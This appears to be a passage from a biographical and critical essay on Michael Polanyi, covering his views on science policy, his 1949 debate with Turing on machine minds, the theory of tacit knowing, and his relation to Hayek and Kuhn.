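Polanyi (1962) later made the argument most clearly in *The Republic of Science*, where he asked how a group of helpers could finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces equally and work apart, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. If each works apart with a copy of every piece, the team will do little better than its best member would alone. They do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible.

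If a director decides every move, the helpers no longer act on the openings they see, and the team can do only what one person can think of.

Scientists adjust their work to one another's published results. A chemist may see a use for a new result that nobody else would, because of what that chemist already knows. A central office would have to collect all this knowledge before it could give sensible orders, and much of it exists only as one specialist's sense of what might work next. Polanyi regarded the market as a special case of the same process, in which businesses adjust to prices as scientists adjust to results.

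Polanyi's argument works better for a jigsaw than for science, because a jigsaw has one solution and people rarely dispute whether a piece fits. His own theory of adsorption was public from 1916, yet the most eminent scientists in the field rejected it for years. A director could also do something more sensible than choose every move, such as sending extra helpers to a neglected part of the puzzle.

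### Who sets the priorities?

Governments and other funders regularly divide money between fields such as physics and medicine. Polanyi did not object to public funding, even from a single source, as long as funders followed scientific opinion. He argued that if weaker work wins support in one field than in another, the field with the weaker work is getting too much money, and some of it should move to the other.

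This requires comparing very different fields, which no one person can do. Polanyi's solution was to have scientists judge work in the fields next to their own. An astronomer cannot assess medical research but can assess some physics, physicists can assess some chemistry, and so on. Common standards spread through these overlaps without anyone having to understand all of science.

His main evidence was an episode from 1945. The University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi objected that universities should appoint the ablest people they could find, whatever their subject. Manchester had done so with four professors of physics in a row, Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, each of whom worked in a field that was then rare. Polanyi helped to draw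 up the chemistry list anyway, and found it vague and trivial. After a year the Royal Society sent the universities seven main recommendations. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, its professor of physical chemistry.

Polanyi concluded that the Royal Society had demonstrated an impossibility like those on which physicists base their laws. It had demonstrated much less, because it sent out advice that universities were free to ignore, and a funder who can open and close laboratories has far more power.

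Polanyi had a better example in relativity. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people could not foresee this months beforehand, no planner could have directed Einstein towards it forty years earlier. But the bomb itself came from a vast project in which scientists worked towards a goal set by a government. Polanyi's argument allowed for such emergencies and excluded industrial and government laboratories.

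Polanyi called the aim of guiding academic research towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". This goes too far, because funders can decide which fields have the people and equipment to make discoveries, even though they cannot order a discovery. The public also cannot use scientific merit to judge how much a cure for a disease is worth compared with a new theory of the stars. Polanyi's case is much stronger against officials who choose individual problems than against a government that sets broad budgets.

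Jacobs raises a different doubt, about how spontaneous this order is. Polanyi himself describes influential scientists who control appointments, publication and grants and can speed up or delay a whole line of research, so people can lack freedom even where nobody is in overall charge.

### Belief, liberty and Hayek

Polanyi accepted scientific opinion as an authority and thought scientists had good reason to submit to it. In *Science, Faith and Society* (1946), he argued that scientists form a community through a shared faith that there is a truth to find, not through a fixed method, and that they discipline themselves to find it. A state that denies this truth, as Bukharin had, therefore attacks the foundation of science, and so does a thoroughgoing sceptic.

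*The Logic of Liberty* (1951), a collection of essays, extends the argument to society as a whole. It mainly argues that a free society depends on shared beliefs in things such as truth and justice, and not simply on leaving people alone. Polanyi distinguished private liberty, the freedom to do as one likes, from public liberty, the freedom of a judge or a scientist to serve an ideal according to their own judgement. He cared much more about public liberty. He thought one could learn little about a society from its private liberty, and even claimed that Soviet citizens under Stalin had more of it than the English had in the nineteenth century.

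Polanyi disagreed with Hayek about the purpose of spontaneous orders, although both men defended markets and attended the first meeting of Hayek's Mont Pelerin Society, a group of liberal intellectuals, in 1947. Hayek held that a spontaneous order has no purpose and that its rules let people pursue whatever ends they choose. Polanyi thought that each order in intellectual life serves a particular ideal, as science serves truth. Hayek classed science as an organisation because its members share a single goal.

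Hayek and Polanyi also disagreed about economics. Hayek opposed Keynes's remedy for unemployment and warned that central planning would take away people's freedom. Polanyi thought this warning conceded too much, because it implied that planning could work if people gave up their freedom. He calculated that putting 100,000 businesses under one central office would cut production to a hundred-thousandth of its previous level. The figure is implausible because it assumes that the office can make no more adjustments than a single business and delegates none of them.

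### The new chair and the lost one

In May 1947 the University of Aberdeen invited Polanyi to give the Gifford Lectures, which later grew into *Personal Knowledge*. He planned to ask for two years' leave from chemistry, but in March 1948 Manchester, under Vice-Chancellor John Stopford, let him exchange his chair for one in social studies. Mullins, in *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi’s Gifford Lectures*, credits Polanyi's friends at the university with the exchange, and Jones says that Manchester offered him the post, which carried few teaching duties, to keep him. Because of the move, his research student Gowenlock lost the chance to stay on as an assistant lecturer.

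Professional philosophers had some reason to doubt the new professor. He had no training in their subject, and he held that science rests on beliefs nobody can prove, while the logical positivists were dismissing unverifiable claims as nonsense. Dorothy Emmet, a philosopher at Manchester, was more sympathetic. Mullins (2022) describes in *The Journal Humanitas as an Incubator of Polanyi’s Ideas* how she worked with him on a university quarterly, where she published her own criticism of positivism.

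Polanyi lectured in the spring of 1950 at the University of Chicago, which then offered him a permanent chair of social philosophy from October 1951. He resigned from Manchester and applied for an American visa in January 1951. The Harvard Crimson's *Teachers Protest Bar Of Anti-Commie Prof* (1952) reported that the State Department could not find his papers until 30 September, the day before the job began. He lost the post, and Manchester took him back. Chicago then offered him a visiting professorship, but in June 1952 the State Department ruled him inadmissible under the McCarran Act, a law meant to keep out communists.

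The department never told him exactly why. According to Nye, the ostensible reason was that he had belonged to the Galileo Circle, a student society, in Budapest. Polanyi himself suspected two wartime contacts. He had joined a society for cultural relations with the Soviet Union to get translations, and left after a year when he found that communists controlled it. He had also spoken to a group of German exiles, whose council wrote to object to his attacks on Soviet restrictions on scientists.

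Polanyi said that the vice-consul in Liverpool who interviewed him had not read a page of his work and asked whether his writings defended the Russian regime. Consular caution may explain the visa refusal better than any evidence against him. *Time*'s Science column reported the view of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that consuls found it safer to refuse a scientist than to risk their careers by admitting the wrong one. Blackett could not get a visa in these years either. Polanyi received his in 1953, too late for the Chicago chair.

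## Turing, the Gifford Lectures and the theory of tacit knowing, 1947–1976

On 27 October 1949 Polanyi and Dorothy Emmet brought a group of Manchester scientists to the philosophy department to discuss whether a machine could have a mind. The university had recently built one of the first electronic computers. Max Newman, the mathematician who directed its computing laboratory, came with Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of general-purpose computing machines in 1936. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young also attended. Somebody in the department took rough notes, which the Turing scholar Jack Copeland later published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. At one point the note-taker seems to have attributed to Polanyi a view of Turing's that Polanyi was objecting to.

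### Can a machine represent the mind?

Gonçalves (2020) reports in *Machines will think* that Polanyi had sent Newman and Turing a paper several weeks earlier. Blum (2010) printed it for the first time in *Can the Mind Be Represented by a Machine?*. The paper treats a computing machine as equivalent to a formal system, which consists of symbols, axioms and exact rules for deriving one line of symbols from another. This means that if a person can do something no formal system can do, no machine can do it either.

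The logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent F cannot prove it. That is what G states, so we conclude that G is true. We can then add G to the axioms, but the stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on for ever. Polanyi concluded that only a human mind could carry out this process, because it depends on reflecting on a system from outside, and he called the argument conclusive.

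Polanyi made a similar argument from Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Tarski had shown that no consistent formal language can contain a word meaning "true" that applies to all its own sentences, because it would produce paradoxes like "This sentence is false". Polanyi wrote that our minds are not limited in this way. Someone pencilled on his copy, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

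The rest of the paper relies less on logic. Lawmakers in France and Switzerland had tried and failed to make judges apply the law without interpreting it. Polanyi thought they were bound to fail, because a rule about how to apply rules would itself need applying. He also accepted that a brain working as a machine could not determine the mind, so if the brain does determine the mind, it must obey laws that nobody has yet conceived.

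Newman replied that the Gödel step follows a definite rule. A machine can take F, construct G, add it to the axioms and start again on the resulting system, F1. This refutes Polanyi's claim that only a mind can carry out the procedure, but the argument can continue, because a machine that works through F, F1, F2 and so on is equivalent to one larger formal system, which also has a sentence it cannot prove. A person can identify that sentence, and an engineer can then build a machine that includes it as an axiom.

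Polanyi also did not address a difficulty with the human side of the comparison. We know that G is true only if we know that F is consistent, and F can prove that G follows from its consistency. The person adds only confidence that F is consistent, which is closer to the unproved beliefs Polanyi would soon spend years defending than to a superior power of deduction. Newman thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, and he wanted to settle this by experiment.

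Polanyi fell back on what he called the semantic function. As he later explained in *Personal Knowledge*, a formal system works only because someone recognises its symbols, takes its axioms to assert something and accepts its proofs as proofs. Nobody can replace all these acts with further rules, because someone would have to understand and accept those rules too.

Late in the discussion, Polanyi said that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find out the program of even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. The next year, in his article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he described a short program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied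 anyone to work out from the answers what it would do next.

Turing was right that our ignorance of the rules does not show that there are none, but he had not shown that anyone could specify a mind. Polanyi replied that experiments cannot decide a question of logic. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who was present, thought that Turing was talking about the brain and Polanyi about the mind. Polanyi's argument largely fails if a complete description of the brain would also describe the mind.

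At the meeting, Turing described a machine that would go back over its steps after reaching a contradiction. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this. "Yes – mathematicians," said Turing, and someone murmured, "are mathematicians human beings?"

Gonçalves cites a Christmas Eve postcard as evidence of a second meeting that December. Its writer thought a computer might have sorted out the arguments. Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine*, describes the October meeting as a stimulus to Turing's 1950 article. In that article, Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also answered an objection that Gonçalves traces to Polanyi, that no set of rules covers everything people do.

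In *Personal Knowledge* Polanyi gave up the argument he had called conclusive. He accepted that Turing had shown how a machine could go on adding Gödel's sentences as new axioms, but he still held that nobody could feed an unspecifiable skill into a machine. He dismissed the imitation game too quickly in a footnote, saying that Turing had merely asked whether a machine could deceive us about its nature as well as a human being could. Turing's point was that we judge whether other people think by what they say and do, so we need a reason for judging machines differently.

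### The Gifford Lectures

In 1947 Aberdeen invited Polanyi to give the Gifford Lectures, starting in the autumn of 1949, but he postponed them three times. According to Mullins, he first moved the start to the spring of 1950, and then to that autumn. He offered to resign, but the vice-chancellor would not let him. In January 1950 his psychiatrist ordered him to take time off, and he postponed the lectures again. He gave ten between 7 May and 4 June 1951 and ten more in November 1952, with the American visa trouble in between.

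Polanyi had help from Marjorie Grene, a philosopher he met in Chicago in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for her to spend six weeks working with him on the second series of Gifford Lectures, and she put her own work aside for years to help turn the lectures into a book. He wrote that almost every page had benefited from her criticism. In 1957 he gave her the lecture typescripts. He had revised them since giving the lectures, so they don't show exactly what the audience heard. *Personal Knowledge* came out on 20 June 1958.

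Polanyi called the lectures "Commitment, In Quest of a Post-Critical Philosophy". By critical philosophy he meant the tradition, going back at least to Descartes, that tries to reach certainty by doubting whatever one cannot prove. He wanted to replace it with a fiduciary philosophy, one that rests openly on beliefs we hold responsibly but cannot prove. Grene called this "a kind of lay Augustinianism". On this view, we reason by trying to clarify and improve what we already believe, while recognising that we might be mistaken.

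### The argument of *Personal Knowledge*

Polanyi's central claim is that knowledge always depends on the knower. A scientist has to decide whether a pattern in the data is real or an accident, and whether an odd result refutes a theory or comes from a dirty flask. Rules help with these decisions, but somebody must judge when a rule applies. Polanyi remarked that if he had taken every anomaly in his laboratory at face value, research would have become a wild-goose chase. He had, for example, kept his analysis of cellulose despite two dots in the wrong place.

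This judgement is a skill, and people can have a skill without being able to explain it. One of his favourite examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve on that side. For small angles, the radius r of the curve follows the rule

r = v² / (gα),

where v is the speed, α the angle of tilt in radians and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6°) needs a curve with a radius of about 25 metres. At half the speed, the radius is only about 6 metres. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

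Polanyi held that scientific knowledge is personal without being a matter of taste. He distinguished personal knowledge from subjective states, such as a toothache, which we merely undergo. A scientist who announces a discovery makes a claim about something independent of the scientist and asserts it with what Polanyi called universal intent, meaning that everyone else ought to accept it too. The Gifford Archives' summary of *Personal Knowledge* notes that the claim must also be capable of being false. If it is true, it makes contact with a hidden reality that may later be revealed in ways its discoverer could not have imagined. Kepler, for example, found a law relating the planets' distances from the sun to the time they take to orbit it, and decades later Newton explained it by gravitation.

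This answers the charge that, for Polanyi, believing something makes it true, but it does not help anyone choose between two people who are equally committed. Lysenko's followers could also hold their beliefs sincerely and expect everyone to accept them. Nye thinks Polanyi would have ruled Lysenko out because Lysenko had never served a proper scientific apprenticeship. But this leaves the decision to established scientists, who had been wrong about Polanyi's own theory of adsorption. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this kind of view elitist. Polanyi offered no test for identifying the right commitment in advance and did not believe there could be one.

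### From clues to meaning

One of the 1952 lectures was called "Two Kinds of Awareness", and Polanyi spent much of the next two decades developing the distinction. He gave a compact account in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). Someone first using a stick to feel their way in the dark notices it jerking against their palm. With practice they stop focusing on the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching a step or a wall. They still depend on the sensations in their hand, but they attend *from* these *to* the thing at the far end. Polanyi called their awareness of the jerks subsidiary and their awareness of the wall focal. Tacit knowing is the act of integrating subsidiary awareness into focal awareness.

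The jerks now seem to happen at the tip of the stick, and they have acquired a meaning, which is the wall. The user takes the wall to be real, and so expects it to have features that the stick has not yet touched. If they turn their attention back to their palm, they no longer perceive the wall and feel only jerks. In the same way, pianists can paralyse themselves by concentrating on their fingers, and a word repeated often enough becomes a noise.

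We recognise a face by relying on its features in this way, so we can pick out one person among thousands without being able to say how. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes Polanyi's best-known summary of the idea, from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". He also thought that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. A learner can memorise a driving manual, but has to find out what its words refer to in the car, and can drive well only when he or she no longer focuses on the text.

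Polanyi found experimental support for tacit knowing in the work of the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.

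The experiment supports Polanyi less than he thought, because the experimenters had a complete list of the syllables. It shows that a person may be unable to state what they know, but not that nobody else could state it. Turing had made much the same objection in 1949. Polanyi's better argument is that a list of clues cannot replace relying on them. Suppose a physiologist mapped everything that happened in the eyes and brain of a man looking at a tree. The man attends *from* these events to the tree, but the physiologist would be looking *at* them and so would not see the tree.

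He also applied this to other minds, holding that we know what someone thinks or feels by attending from their actions to the mind those actions express. He called this dwelling in those actions. He therefore argued in the 1966 essay that we should not credit a machine with thoughts or feelings, even if it behaved exactly as a thinking person would. This gives the reason missing from his footnote on Turing, but it is insufficient because people could read a machine's behaviour in the same way, and Polanyi needed an independent reason to say they were mistaken.

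Polanyi's claim about skills has held up less well than his claim about minds. Engineers no longer have to write down a skill before a machine can have it, because a neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections. Shevchenko (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge*, sees this change in chess between Deep Blue, which relied on explicit knowledge, and AlphaZero, whose knowledge is opaque. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, thinks Polanyi underestimated early work on neural networks, which resemble tacit knowing in the way they combine many clues into one result. But Lowney denies that today's systems dwell in their clues or experience any meaning. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns a system's internal causal structure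 and does not require a person who relies on clues. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, find that physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves largely because of conversations with other experts, which language models do not have access to. This is a limit of the models' data, and recordings might remove it. Polanyi was right that experts cannot write out all they know, but wrong to infer that a machine could not acquire their skills. Whether such a machine understands anything remains open.

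### Oxford, the later books and Kuhn

Polanyi left Manchester for a senior research fellowship at Merton College, Oxford. Nye dates the move to 1959, while other accounts date it to 1958. In *The Study of Man* (1959) he argued that history and the natural sciences are not two separate kinds of knowledge. The knower takes part in both, but more deeply when the subject is another human being.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi argued that the world has levels that match the structure of tacit knowing. His example in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* was his wristwatch. Its parts obey the laws of physics, but those laws do not require the parts to be arranged to tell the time. A watchmaker arranges them using principles that belong to a higher level. Polanyi thought that life is related to chemistry, and the mind to the body, in a similar way. A physicist could object that a full description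 of the parts and their positions would still predict every movement of the hands. The description would leave out what the watch was for, but that omission supports a weaker conclusion than Polanyi wanted.

His last book, *Meaning* (1975), which he wrote with Harry Prosch, extended his account of knowledge to art, myth and religion, as *Notes on Michael Polanyi* describes. He died the following year.

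By then Thomas Kuhn had made some of Polanyi's ideas famous with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, published in 1962. He had presented its argument at a conference in Oxford the year before. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, which they do not try to refute and abandon only in occasional revolutions. Polanyi commented that he had been trying to draw attention to this very view. He had some reason to say so, since in *Science, Faith and Society* (1946) he had described science as a community with a shared faith.

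Kuhn acknowledged in his book that Polanyi had developed a very similar theme about knowledge that scientists gain through practice and cannot fully state. How much else he owed to Polanyi is harder to establish. Nye points out that the Polish bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck had made many of the same arguments in 1935, and Kuhn brought Fleck to wider notice. Other similarities between Kuhn and Polanyi therefore do not prove that Kuhn took those ideas from Polanyi.

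Kuhn and Polanyi also disagreed about truth. Kuhn doubted that successive paradigms bring scientists closer to what nature is really like, while Polanyi thought scientists were right to trust their tradition because it puts them in touch with reality. Nye observes that Polanyi has influenced historians and sociologists of science more than philosophers, and suggests that philosophers may have found it hard to understand how knowledge could be personal without being subjective.
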